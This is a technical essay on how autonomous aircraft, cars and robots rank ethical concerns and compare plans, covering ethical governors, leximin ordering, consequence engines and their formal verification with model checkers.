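A machine can also leave the hardest decisions to a person. *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions on a Road Traffic Scenario* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021) describes a system for self-driving cars that does this. One agent drives the car according to the rules of the road. An ethical agent monitors the traffic and the driving agent, and recommends actions. The driving agent can accept a recommendation, ask for an alternative or ignore it, so the ethical agent has less power than a governor with a veto. A human driver must be ready to take control.

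The ethical agent gives each plan a score that depends on its outcome:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Other road users are safe | 10 |
| The car's passengers are safe | 10 |
| The car has obeyed the traffic rules | 9 |
| Minor damage to the car | −1 |
| Minor damage to an object such as a traffic sign | −2 |

It recommends the plan with the higher score. If two plans have the same score, it either tries another plan or warns the human driver and starts a handover.

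Alves and colleagues give two examples in which a pedestrian hurries across the road while the car has a green light. In the first, no other car is behind. Braking scores 10 because it keeps the pedestrian safe, and driving on scores 9 because it respects the green light. The ethical agent recommends braking, even though Alves and colleagues count stopping at a green light as a breach of the traffic rules. In the second, another car is behind. One plan scores 10 for the pedestrian's safety and the other scores 10 for the passengers' safety, so the ethical agent tells the human to take over.

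The design follows the ethics code that a German government committee drew up for automated vehicles. According to the code, no program can resolve a genuine life-or-death dilemma beyond ethical question, and technology cannot replace the moral judgement of a responsible driver. Handing the decision to the driver also makes it clearer who is accountable. But if a pedestrian is already in the road, the driver may have only a second or two to react and may not have been paying attention.

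Equal scores are also a poor test for a dilemma. Two equally safe ways around a parked van would both score 10, and if the agent found no better plan, it would call on the driver unnecessarily. Ethan treats plans that tie as equally ethical and can carry out either. Alves and colleagues had not yet implemented their system but planned to build it in Gwendolen and check it with AJPF.

An unmanned aircraft cannot rely on handing over to its pilot, because the radio link may fail. A handover is more practical when the problem develops slowly, such as a fuel shortage that the agent detects half an hour before it has to land. The agent could ask the pilot to decide by a certain time and carry out its own choice if no answer came.

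### Stopping or failing the task

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, requires the company's AI models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This policy is sensible if failure does little harm, as when a model leaves a report unfinished. It is also much easier to verify than a ranking of harms, because the model never has to choose which rule to break.

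An aircraft in flight has no safe equivalent to stopping. Dennis and Fisher pointed out in 2024 that their aircraft agent must select a plan in every situation. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, and if it is on a collision course, doing nothing may be the worst choice. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs out, and hovering in front of an intruder is not safe. Landing at once is the closest option to stopping, but in the intruder scenario that plan had the most violations.

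A car has a better chance of stopping safely. The German code requires an automated vehicle to reach a "safe condition" by itself in an emergency, which might mean pulling over at the side of the road. But a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the people behind it.

For an aircraft, it therefore makes sense to treat "carry on as before" as a plan and annotate it like any other. The planner did this in the brake-failure scenario, where continuing straight ahead was one of the three routes and risked hitting the manned aircraft. It did not offer that option in the intruder scenario. If it had, the annotation would presumably have been a possible collision with an aircraft, the same as for returning to base. The agent would then have had no ethical reason to prefer turning back over flying straight at the intruder.

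## Ranking harms and comparing plans

In the intruder scenario, the agent chose the left turn because that plan's worst violation had the lowest rank. The full rule for comparing plans must also cover plans whose worst violations are equally bad, and it depends on a policy that the developer has to write first.

### Writing an ethical policy

Dennis and colleagues begin with four concerns for a civilian aircraft, ranked from worst to least bad: harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. They call these *formal*, a term from moral philosophy for concerns that apply in any situation.

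A formal concern does not tell the agent which actions would violate it. Moving ten metres to the left may injure someone if the aircraft is on the ground, but is usually harmless in the air. The developer therefore has to work out, for each flight phase, which observable outcomes would violate each formal concern. These outcomes give the *concrete* concerns, which the 2013 paper calls "substantive". Each entry in the policy has the form

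E(c, φ, i)

where c is the context (such as lining up for take-off), φ is the concrete concern, and i is its rank, from 1 upwards. The prototype assumes that the aircraft is in only one context at a time, so the agent uses only the entries for that context. These are the policies for the three published scenarios:

| Rank | Brake failure | Erratic intruder | Low fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | Colliding with people |
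| 4 | Colliding with a manned aircraft | Colliding with aircraft | Damaging critical infrastructure |
| 3 | Colliding with people | Colliding with objects on the ground | Colliding with objects on the ground |
| 2 | Colliding with airport hardware | Breaking the turn-right rule; breaking the 500-foot rule | Breaking the 500-foot rule |
| 1 | Damaging own aircraft | – | Damaging own aircraft |

The intruder policy has two concerns at rank 2. The 2013 paper describes a policy as a total order, but Dennis and Fisher restated the definition in 2024 as a "total (not necessarily strict) order", which means the developer must be able to compare any two concerns but may judge them equally bad.

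A concrete policy is supposed to refine the formal one, but these policies do not fully do so. The formal list ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, while the brake-failure and low-fuel policies rank damage to the aircraft last. That order may be justified because other pilots rely on runway lights, but the paper gives no reason for it. None of the three policies mentions animals either, so an aircraft short of fuel would treat a field of cattle as empty unless its planner counted cattle as objects on the ground.

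The printed code for the brake failure ranks harms in the opposite direction from the paper's text, from 4 for damaging the aircraft itself down to 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. The code for the intruder scenario matches the text, with high numbers for the worst violations. If a developer combined the brake-failure code with the published rule for comparing plans, the aircraft would continue straight into the manned aircraft. The reversal is presumably a printing error, because the paper reports that the agent turned left.

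### The plan order

The *plan order* is the rule that compares two plans by the ranks of the concerns they would violate. Dennis and colleagues wanted it to favour plans that violate the fewest concerns, "both in number and in gravity". Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns that plans p₁ and p₂ violate. As printed in 2013, p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if either of these conditions holds:

1. S₂ contains a concern with a higher rank than every concern in S₂.
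2. S₁ contains fewer concerns of some rank i than S₂ does, and for each concern in S₁ with a rank above i, there is exactly one concern in S₂ of the same rank.

No plan can meet the first condition as printed, because no concern can outrank every member of a set that includes it. The final S₂ is evidently a misprint for S₁. With this correction, a plan loses if its worst violation is worse than any violation in the other plan.

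When ranks tie, the words "exactly one" in the second condition can make each of two plans more ethical than the other. Suppose p₁ violates two concerns of rank 3, while p₂ violates one of rank 3 and one of rank 2. Then p₂ is more ethical than p₁ because it has fewer violations at rank 3. But p₁ is also more ethical than p₂, because it has fewer violations at rank 2 and each of its rank-3 concerns has exactly one counterpart in S₂. To avoid this, each concern in S₁ needs a different counterpart.

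It is simpler to state the whole order in terms of counts. If r is the worst rank in the policy, each plan has a count vector

n(p) = (n_r, …, n₂, n₁)

where n_i is the number of concerns of rank i that the plan would violate. The agent compares two vectors from the left, starting with the worst rank. At the first position where they differ, the plan with the lower count is more ethical. If they never differ, the plans are equally ethical. This is how people compare two numbers with the same number of digits, except that here the smaller one wins.

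The count order is total, meaning that any two plans can be compared. Either their vectors are identical and the plans tie, or one vector has the lower count at the first position where they differ.

The comparison is also transitive, which means that if plan A beats plan B, and B beats C, then A beats C. Take the worst rank at which the three plans do not all have the same count. At that rank, A's count cannot be higher than B's, and B's cannot be higher than C's. Since the three counts are not all equal, A's must be lower than C's. The plans have equal counts at every worse rank, so A beats C. The comparisons therefore cannot form a cycle, and any finite list of plans contains at least one that no other plan on the list beats.

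Other researchers use the same order. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines it for robots by counting the values that a plan satisfies at each level of priority. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) states it in formulas and in a short C program. Researchers who study preferences usually call it the *leximin* ordering, one of several that Lang (2003) surveys in *Logical preference representation and combinatorial vote*.

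There is also a mathematical argument for choosing it. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, proved that only one rule meets a short list of conditions. Their theorem covers advantages as well as disadvantages. For harms alone, and assuming that an extra violation never improves a plan, the conditions are roughly these:

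- If one plan's worst violation is worse than the other's, it loses.
- The rule compares every pair of plans, and its verdicts are transitive, including ties.
- Concerns that both plans violate make no difference.
- If each plan violates a single concern, the ranks of those two concerns decide.

Only the count order satisfies all the conditions. A developer who wants a different rule has to give up at least one of them, and the first is the most open to dispute.

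The count order also makes decisions easy to explain because, as Grandi and colleagues point out, a single level of priority always decides between two plans. An accident investigator could read in the log that the aircraft turned left instead of right because of rank 3, the rank for collisions with people.

Comparing two plans takes little computation, but finding the best plan can take a great deal. Grandi and colleagues proved that, in their setting, deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve every problem of this kind. Deciding whether some plan would satisfy every value is just as hard. Ethan avoids both problems by comparing only the plans it already has.

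### The brake failure and the fuel shortage

These are the counts for the three routes in the brake-failure scenario:

| Plan | Rank 4 | Rank 3 | Rank 2 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Continue straight on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent rejects continuing straight on at rank 4 because the aircraft could hit the manned aircraft. At rank 3, it rejects turning right in favour of turning left because the aircraft could hit the member of staff. The agent therefore turns left, even though this plan violates two concerns and continuing straight on violates only one.

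If the left turn were impossible, the agent would turn right, towards the member of staff, because the policy ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as worse than one with people on the ground. The published scenario doesn't test this ranking, because the left turn is better than both alternatives whichever collision is ranked as worse.

In the low-fuel scenario, the agent receives a fuel alert and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places to land:

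| Plan | Rank 5 | Rank 4 | Rank 3 | Rank 2 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field with people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty public road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The governor rules out the field with people at rank 5. The other two plans tie at rank 4 because both risk damaging critical infrastructure. The governor then picks the road at rank 3 because the aircraft would not hit objects on the ground there. All three plans break the 500-foot rule, so that rule doesn't affect the choice.

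Only part of this result depends on the ranks. Landing in the field with power lines violates every concern that landing on the road does, so the road would be preferred to that field under any ranking. The road is preferred to the field with people only because the policy ranks hitting people as worse than damaging infrastructure.

The example also shows why the agent needs concrete concerns. In Dennis and Fisher's 2024 version, which uses only the four formal concerns, landing on the road and landing in the field with power lines each violate only the concern about property. The two options therefore rank equally, and an agent that used these annotations could land among the power lines.

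However, with a longer list of concerns, the result can depend on how the developer divides them up. Suppose a developer replaces "colliding with people" with two concerns of the same rank, one for airport staff and one for passengers. A plan that endangers both groups now has two violations at that rank instead of one, and may lose a comparison that it would previously have tied. Overlapping concerns can have a similar effect. For example, an aircraft that hits a power line might violate both the concern about infrastructure and the one about objects on the ground. It seems sensible to define concerns so that each outcome falls under only one.

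### Ties and cycles

Small changes to the wording of the plan order can make it fail. In Dennis's informal summary on a slide from a 2021 talk, the agent first compares the worst concern that each plan violates and the other does not. If these are equally bad, the plan that violates more concerns is worse.

This summary works when every concern has its own rank, as in the brake-failure and low-fuel policies. With tied ranks, a literal reading can produce a cycle. The following example is not from Dennis's talk. Concerns a and b have rank 3, concern c has rank 2, and concerns d, e, f and g have rank 1. Three plans violate them as follows:

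| Plan | Rank 3 | Rank 2 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | c | g |
| B | b | – | d, e, f |
| C | b | c | – |

The summary gives these results:

- **A beats B.** They have no violations in common, and the worst on each side has rank 3. A violates three concerns and B violates four.
- **B beats C.** Both violate b. Of the remaining concerns, B's worst has rank 1 and C's has rank 2.
- **C beats A.** Both violate c. The worst remaining concern on each side has rank 3. C violates two concerns in total and A violates three.

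Every plan loses to another, so there is no best plan. If an agent went through the list and kept the better plan at each step, its ethical choice would depend on the order in which the planner happened to return the plans. It would choose C if the order was A, B, C, but A if the order was B, C, A.

The count vectors are (1, 1, 1) for A, (1, 0, 3) for B and (1, 1, 0) for C. The count order therefore ranks B best, then C, then A. The summary's comparison of A with B is wrong because it puts B's three minor violations ahead of rank 2, where B has none.

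If the agent did not count violations, it would cancel the concerns that two plans share, compare the worst ones left, and declare a tie if neither was worse. Dubois and colleagues show that strict preferences under this rule never form a cycle, but that ties are not transitive. In the example, A would tie with both B and C, even though B beats C. The agent could then choose A, because no plan beats it, although A comes last in the count order.

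Two plans tie under the count order only if they have the same number of violations at every rank. Ethan may then carry out either plan. Drechsler and Plump's program instead reports that the ethical model is "underdetermined", meaning that it does not settle the choice. Another part of the system can then ask a person, add another ethical property or use a non-ethical criterion. Drechsler and Plump object to arbitrary tie-breakers because these make the choice seem more ethically certain than the model justifies. An aircraft on a collision course cannot wait for a person to answer, but it could log the tie and pick the quicker manoeuvre.

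Counting also treats different concerns of the same rank as interchangeable, which a developer may not want. Grandi and colleagues offer a stricter alternative. At the first level where two plans differ, one ranks higher only if it satisfies every value the other satisfies and at least one more. If one plan violates only concern a and another only concern b, they are incomparable, whereas under the count order they tie. Dubois and colleagues explain that choosing at random makes sense when two options are equally good, but when they are incomparable, either choice leaves some reason for regret. The stricter version lets a developer see which choices are hard, but the agent still needs some way to make them.

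### When lesser harms add up

Under the count order, no number of lower-ranked harms can outweigh a higher-ranked one. For example, a plan that violates one concern of rank 4 is ranked as worse than a plan that violates every concern of rank 3 and below. Philosophers call this *lexical priority*.

This ranking is easy to defend when one harm is much worse than the other. Breaking any number of runway lights seems better than killing someone. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, reports that many people would save one person from death rather than spare any number of others a very minor harm.

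But Voorhoeve also reports that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. The paper *On Limited Aggregation* describes an influential explanation of this pair of judgements, which draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this view, paralysis is close enough to death in seriousness to count as "relevant" to it, so many cases of paralysis can together outweigh one death. No number of mild headaches can outweigh a death, because a mild headache is not serious enough to be relevant.

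A system of ranks can reproduce the judgement about headaches but not the one about paralysis. If death ranks above paralysis, no number of paralysed people can outweigh one death. If they share a rank, they count equally, so two cases of paralysis outweigh one death. No choice of ranks can express the view that a thousand cases of paralysis outweigh one death but two do not. That would take numerical weights, which ranks are not. Drechsler and Plump, for example, say that a priority of 100 in their system is not "twice as valuable" as one of 50.

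Ethan does not add up victims, so a field with one person in it and a field with a hundred people each have a single violation at rank 5.

The low-fuel policy shows how strict ranks can give a poor result when harms are close in severity. Suppose the aircraft can land only on an empty road or in a farmyard, where it would hit a barn and be wrecked. The road landing risks damaging infrastructure (rank 4) and breaks the 500-foot rule (rank 2). The farmyard landing violates concerns of ranks 3, 2 and 1. The agent chooses the farmyard because landing there violates no rank 4 concern. Most pilots would probably prefer the road, which they might not damage at all.

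Strict priorities are harder to defend when harms are uncertain. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that they then lead to absurd or paradoxical results, while *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that they can still give satisfactory guidance.

Strict ranks seem best suited to a short list of harms that differ greatly in seriousness. If two harms are similarly serious, the developer could give them the same rank but should then check that treating them as equal is acceptable. Drechsler and Plump themselves consider a total order of priorities "potentially too rigid".

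They also allow some properties to be "hard", such as a rule against discrimination. Their program rejects an action that violates a hard property only if there is an alternative that violates none. If every action violates a hard property, the program compares the actions using the ordinary priorities, so the system can still violate a hard property. In practice, a hard property works like an extra rank above all the others. An assessor who sees the word "hard" should therefore check what happens when no permitted action is left.

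### Where the agent's own goals fit in

Ethan ranks plans only by their violations. Completing the mission gives a plan no advantage over one that abandons it, unless the two would otherwise tie and the developer has chosen mission completion as a tie-breaker.

Other designs give the agent's goals more weight. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues) describes a BDI agent that checks its plans against norms, such as a ban on evacuating people into an unsafe area. The agent can violate norms step by step if it could not otherwise achieve its goal, and it may violate them because the result has a higher utility. This suits agents that pursue their own interests, but an aircraft that could break a safety rule to deliver faster would be hard to certify.

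Grandi and colleagues instead give goals a place in the ranking. In their example, a hospital robot is delivering blood when someone blocks its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying. Near an operating theatre, the horn is also dangerous. The robot's most important value is avoiding danger, followed by avoiding annoyance. For a routine delivery, its goal of arriving without delay comes last, so it asks. For urgent surgery, the goal moves above avoiding annoyance, and the robot sounds the horn. Near the theatre it still asks, however urgent the delivery, because the goal never moves above avoiding danger.

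An aircraft could use the same arrangement. For example, a medical delivery might justify some damage to the aircraft, but the developer could set a limit so that the delivery never justified a risk to people.

### Duties that arise only after a violation

A chain of contrary-to-duty obligations can lead the agent to a different plan than a ranking would, even though the two look similar. Suppose a developer wrote the low-fuel policy as such a chain. The first duty would be to avoid people, and each later duty, starting with protecting infrastructure, would apply only if the aircraft had already violated the one before it. The road and the field with power lines both satisfy the first duty, so no other duty would apply, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the road. An Ethan agent would still count the field's extra risks.

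Some real duties do depend on an earlier violation, such as a pilot's duty to notify air traffic controllers after deviating from a clearance. A ranked list of outcomes has no natural place for this duty, because failing to notify them is wrong only if the pilot has deviated. Grandi and colleagues write their values in temporal logic, which can express it:

□(deviated → ◇notified)

If the aircraft deviates, it must eventually notify the controllers. A plan that never deviates satisfies the formula automatically. A developer could give this formula a rank like any other concern, although "eventually" would again set no deadline.

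### Overlapping contexts

Ethan's policies assume that the aircraft is in one context at a time, but emergencies can coincide. Suppose an intruder appears while the aircraft is short of fuel. The intruder policy gives rank 4 to colliding with aircraft, and the low-fuel policy gives rank 4 to damaging critical infrastructure. The two numbers are not comparable, because the developer ranked each concern only against others in the same list. An agent that merged the lists would treat a mid-air collision and a damaged road as equally bad.

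Dennis and colleagues give an abstract example of this problem. In one context, φ₁ has rank 1 and φ₂ has rank 2. In an overlapping context, φ₁ has rank 1 and φ₃ has rank 2. These rankings show that φ₂ and φ₃ are both worse than φ₁, but not how they compare with each other, so the agent cannot rank a plan that violates φ₂ against one that violates φ₃. Two policies may even rank the same pair of concerns in opposite orders. Dennis and colleagues left both problems to future work.

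The count order needs a complete ranking, but an agent can compare some plans without one. Lang gives a suitable rule, called *discrimin* when the ranking is complete. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every concern that only the first plan violates, there is a worse concern that only the second violates. For the aircraft with two emergencies, a plan that breaks only the 500-foot rule is better than one that risks a mid-air collision, because the intruder policy ranks the collision as worse. The rule does not rank the collision against the damaged road.

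A developer could fill such gaps by writing a policy for each combination of contexts. Ten contexts have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, although most would never occur. The developer could instead rank all the concrete concerns in one list and use the context only to decide which ones apply. The agent could then always compare them, but each concern would have the same rank in every context.

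Dennis's 2021 talk describes a more flexible method, in which a *context specification* pairs a condition with a function that changes the ethical policy when the condition is true. For example, a specification could rank a mid-air collision above damage to the road when fuel is low and an intruder aircraft is approaching.

An aircraft may also enter a context that its developer did not foresee, such as an unfamiliar type of airfield. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an agent could represent the airfield. The aircraft would send this agent its formal concerns, and the agent would reply with the outcomes that violate them there. The aircraft would not have to reveal its ranking, but it would still have to rank those outcomes itself. If each outcome took the rank of the formal concern it violates, knocking down a fence would count as being as bad as destroying the control tower's radar.

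## Predicting what each plan would violate

The governor ranks plans by comparing annotations that record which rules each plan would violate. Dennis and colleagues wrote these annotations by hand for the 2013 prototype, but an aircraft in service would have to work them out during the emergency.

### What a wrong annotation does

In the low-fuel scenario, the agent chose an empty road over a field with people in it and a field with power lines. Suppose the aircraft's camera misses the people, so the planner leaves "colliding with people" out of that field's annotation. These are the counts of violations, from rank 5 down to rank 1:

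| Plan | Correct annotation | One concern missing |
|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Field with people | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Empty public road | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) |

The agent now lands in the field where there are people, because the only violation it has on record there is a breach of the 500-foot rule. It has applied the plan order correctly, and the proof still holds.

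A false alarm can also change which plan the agent chooses. If the planner misclassifies a shadow on the road as a pedestrian, the road's counts become (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), and the agent lands among the power lines.

Other prediction errors don't change which plan the agent chooses. If the planner failed to predict that landing on the road breaks the 500-foot rule, the agent would still choose the road, because it does better than both fields at higher ranks. An error about a concern of rank i can affect the comparison of two plans only if they have equal violation counts at every rank above i. Errors at the highest rank can affect any comparison, so developers should test those predictions most thoroughly.

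One annotation in the published intruder scenario is doubtful. The planner listed the turn-right rule as the only rule the left turn would violate, but the intruder matched that turn and stayed on a collision course. If the planner had also listed "colliding with aircraft", the left turn would have had violation counts of (1, 0, 1) for ranks 4 to 2, compared with (1, 0, 0) for returning to base. The agent would then have returned to base immediately, without breaking the turn-right rule.

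Annotations can also go out of date. Ethan stores the planner's plans and works through them without asking for new predictions. By the time the agent turned for base, both aircraft had moved, but the annotations still described the situation before the left turn.

### Simulating each action

A robot can predict violations by simulating its options. In 2014, Winfield and colleagues built a component called the *consequence engine* to do this, and *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes their experiments. The engine intercepts the robot's choice of action, simulates every available action, and scores each result for the robot and for each human. Staying safe scores 0, a collision scores 4, and a fall into a hole scores 10.

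The engine then checks whether the human is equally safe whatever the robot does. If so, the robot takes an action from its default safe set. Otherwise, it takes the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human. For example, if a human is walking towards the hole, the outcome for the human scores 10 if the robot carries on and 4 if it gets in the way. The robot therefore gets in the way, risking a collision it would normally avoid.

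Winfield and colleagues tested this on small wheeled robots called e-pucks, with other e-pucks standing in for humans. The robot never fell into the hole. When one "human" was in danger, the robot diverted it every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise, which "human" moved first, and whether the robot had time to reach both.

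The program on the robots scored each action instead of applying the if-then rule directly. The score was a weighted sum of several factors, including progress towards the goal and danger to the robot and the humans, and the program picked the action with the highest total. With suitable weights, the sum behaves like the rule. But an assessor would have to check the weights, because with the wrong ones, enough progress towards the goal could outweigh danger to a human.

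### The consequence engine on a grid

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the engine in 2015 so that AJPF could check it. Their version ranks the actors, with humans before the robot, and filters the actions in that order. It keeps the actions with the lowest total score for the humans and, from these, the ones with the lowest total for the robot. The robot then picks the remaining action that takes it closest to its goal.

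Here is an invented example with three actions:

| Action | Total for humans | Total for robot |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the goal | 10 | 0 |
| Block the human's path | 4 | 4 |
| Block the human's path, then fall into the hole | 4 | 14 |

The first filter removes the option of carrying on, and the second removes the action that would send the robot into the hole. The robot blocks the human's path and stays out of the hole.

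This differs from Ethan's plan order in two ways. Harms to humans add up, so three collisions (12) count as worse than one fall (10). The priority between actors is absolute, so the engine cannot allow the robot to come slightly too close to a human to save itself from destruction, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

The engine's simulated test world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The simulation predicted a fall whenever a human stood next to the hole, even though that human might stay put.

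AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that no human ever fell, because this was false. In some situations the hole lay between the robot and a human, so the robot could not reach the human in a straight line without falling in.

The researchers therefore proved something weaker. They added two signals to the model, one for when a human was in danger and one for when the robot had a safe path to that human. For the first human, the property is

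□((B danger ∧ B path) → □¬B fallen)

If the robot ever believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path, it never afterwards believes that the human has fallen. The printed formula closes the first bracket too early, so it applies only if the danger and the path last forever. The explanation in the text suggests this is a misprint.

The same property held for the second human, even though the robot cannot rescue two people at once. It held because, whenever both humans moved together in this grid, the hole lay between the robot and the second human. The robot had no safe path, so the property required nothing of it. This layout was accidental and arose because the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner. An assessor who saw only the two proved formulas might think that the robot could rescue both humans.

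The researchers also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculated exact probabilities for the grid. The first human never fell, and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot in the grid therefore always saved at least one human and saved both about 28% of the time. The physical robots did much worse, saving at least one human 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot could cross the whole area in one step.

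Dennis (2014) noted in a software change log that the export wrongly gave the model's end states the properties of the states before them. The workaround was to list the options in a particular order until someone fixed the bug.

Finally, the researchers checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human falling, the robot falling, a human colliding, and the robot colliding. AJPF explored all 65,536 possible sets of annotations and proved that the engine selects an action predicted to let a human fall only if every other action has the same prediction. This result doesn't depend on any grid's layout, but it doesn't show whether the predictions are right.

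The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it could choose a harmless action that leaves the robot with only harmful ones at the next step.

### A robot that proposes its own interventions

Simulating every possible action is practical only if there are few of them. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) instead built an ethical layer that adds options only when they are needed. They tested it with two small humanoid NAO robots, one of which played the human, in a 3 by 2.5 metre area containing a safe object and a dangerous one.

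The layer runs about once a second, in these steps:

1. The robot's ordinary controller suggests tasks, in this case walking to either object.
2. A simulator predicts both robots' paths and measures how close each would come to danger, how close the ethical robot would get to its objective, how far it would walk, and how long it would wait at a meeting point.
3. If every task would let the human come too close to danger, a planner adds three more. They are points on the human's predicted path where the robot could step in, starting with the earliest one it can reach in time.
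4. The simulator tests the new tasks as well.
5. A decision module, written as a BDI agent, picks the best task and passes it to the controller.

The decision module used Asimov's laws as a simple ethical code for testing, with human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. It treated any distance from danger above a threshold as safe enough, so small changes in the measurements did not alter its choice. In most experiments, the danger zone extended 1 metre across the floor from the object and the threshold was 1.5 metres, which left half a metre for simulation errors.

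The simulator makes the strong assumptions that the human walks in a straight line to one of the objects, doesn't know which is dangerous, and stops within half a metre of the robot. It guesses the destination by extending the human's current direction and picking the nearest object. A person on a curved path could look safe until the last moment, and the planner would not step in.

Bremner and colleagues ran five experiments and describe one representative trial of each:

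| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own task was to go to the dangerous object | Went to the safe object instead |
| The human ordered it to the dangerous object | Obeyed |
| The human walked towards the dangerous object | Stopped the human, then went to the safe object |
| The same, but the human had also ordered the robot to the dangerous object | Stopped the human, then obeyed |
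| The human walked towards danger, with extra rules about waiting time and walking distance | Stopped the human later, much closer to the danger |

In the third experiment the robot had five options. Three of them, the two objects and the last meeting point, would have let the human come too close to danger. The robot picked the earlier of the other two points because that point was further from danger. The simulator had misjudged the walking times, so the robot met the human from the side instead of head-on, but the plan still worked because the layer kept updating its predictions. If it had time, an aircraft agent could get the same protection by asking for new annotations before each new plan.

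The layer also keeps a time-stamped log of positions, options, measurements, beliefs and comparisons. The log is especially useful for tracing annotation errors. If the robot fails to stop someone, an investigator can see whether the simulator predicted the wrong path or the decision module made the wrong choice.

To verify the decision module, Bremner and colleagues converted its Python code automatically into a model that AJPF could run. They could not try every possible distance, so they let AJPF supply the result of each comparison. For two tasks and one measurement, either the first is better, the second is better, or neither is. AJPF then checked the module against every combination of results. In simplified notation, the property for Asimov's second law is

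□((B chosen(1) ∧ nearerGoal(2, 1)) → saferForHuman(1, 2))

If the robot chooses task 1 even though task 2 would take it nearer to where the human ordered it to go, task 1 must be safer for the human. The printed formulas for the other two laws do not match their explanations, so a developer reusing them should work from the explanations.

With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each of three properties took between 43 and 52 seconds to check. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. AJPF was trying impossible combinations, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. After the researchers ruled these out, the model had 1,708,076 states, and each check took between 64 and 76 hours.

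Adding a third task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But in the rescue experiments the module compared five, including the two original tasks, so the proof doesn't strictly cover that comparison. A developer could either limit the module to three options at a time or prove by mathematical argument that the result extends to longer lists.

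### Concerns that a physical simulation cannot measure

A loss of privacy or independence is harder to simulate than a distance or a collision. *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022) describes a governor that gives each kind of concern its own agent, called an *evidential reasoner*. Each reasoner recommends an action, and an *arbiter* chooses among the recommendations.

In one of its two case studies, a robot accompanies a person who is inspecting a site with radioactive areas. When radiation is near, the safety reasoner recommends that the robot approach and warn the person. The autonomy reasoner recommends that the robot keep its distance, especially after it has been close for at least four steps in a row, which the reasoner treats as a sign that the person is annoyed. Each reasoner scores its recommendation, and the arbiter multiplies the score by a weight. If both recommendations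 score 3, and the weights are 1.2 for safety and 1 for autonomy, the safety recommendation wins by 3.6 to 3.

In simulations of 200 steps, the person walked into radiation more often when autonomy had more weight. Giving safety more weight annoyed the person more but did not reduce exposure, because warnings already had high scores. Developers can use tests like these to find weights that make one outcome worse without improving another.

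The other case study is a smart home that detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Separate reasoners for safety, law, privacy and reliability each propose an action and mark it "yes", "no" or "maybe". In the sample run, only the privacy reasoner marked its action "yes", so the house warned the teenager and did not tell the parents or the authorities.

This design would have to change before it could supply annotations for Ethan. Each reasoner proposes its own action without assessing the others' proposals, so the arbiter has no information about how dangerous the autonomy reasoner's suggestion is. The plan order would require every reasoner to examine every plan and report which of its concerns the plan might violate. The agent could then combine these reports into one annotation, and a fault in the privacy reasoner would not affect the predictions about safety.

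### Remote risks and near-certain harms

An annotation lists what a plan *might* violate, so the 2013 plan order ranks a remote risk the same as a certainty. Suppose an aircraft short of fuel can land only on a road or in a field, and both landings break the 500-foot rule. On the road, it has a 0.1% chance of hitting someone and may damage the surface, which counts as critical infrastructure. In the field, it has a 90% chance of hitting someone.

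| Plan | Chance of hitting someone | Counts, ranks 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.1% | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Field | 90% | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |

The plans tie at rank 5 because both might hit someone. The agent then breaks the tie at rank 4, choosing the field to protect the road surface. In a thousand such landings, it would hit someone about 900 times, compared with once if it chose the road.

The simplest remedy is to have the planner ignore risks below a threshold. If the threshold were 1%, the road would no longer have a rank 5 violation, and the planner would choose it. But a plan with a 0.9% chance of killing someone would also count as harmless. If a fleet carried out a hundred such plans, the chance of at least one death would be about 60%.

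A developer could instead split the concern into bands, such as "probably colliding with people" and "possibly colliding with people", and give each its own rank. The agent would then choose the road, and the annotations would still be simple lists that a model checker could explore. However, the developer would have to decide how to rank a possible death against guaranteed damage to infrastructure, and the agent would still treat two risks in the same band as equal.

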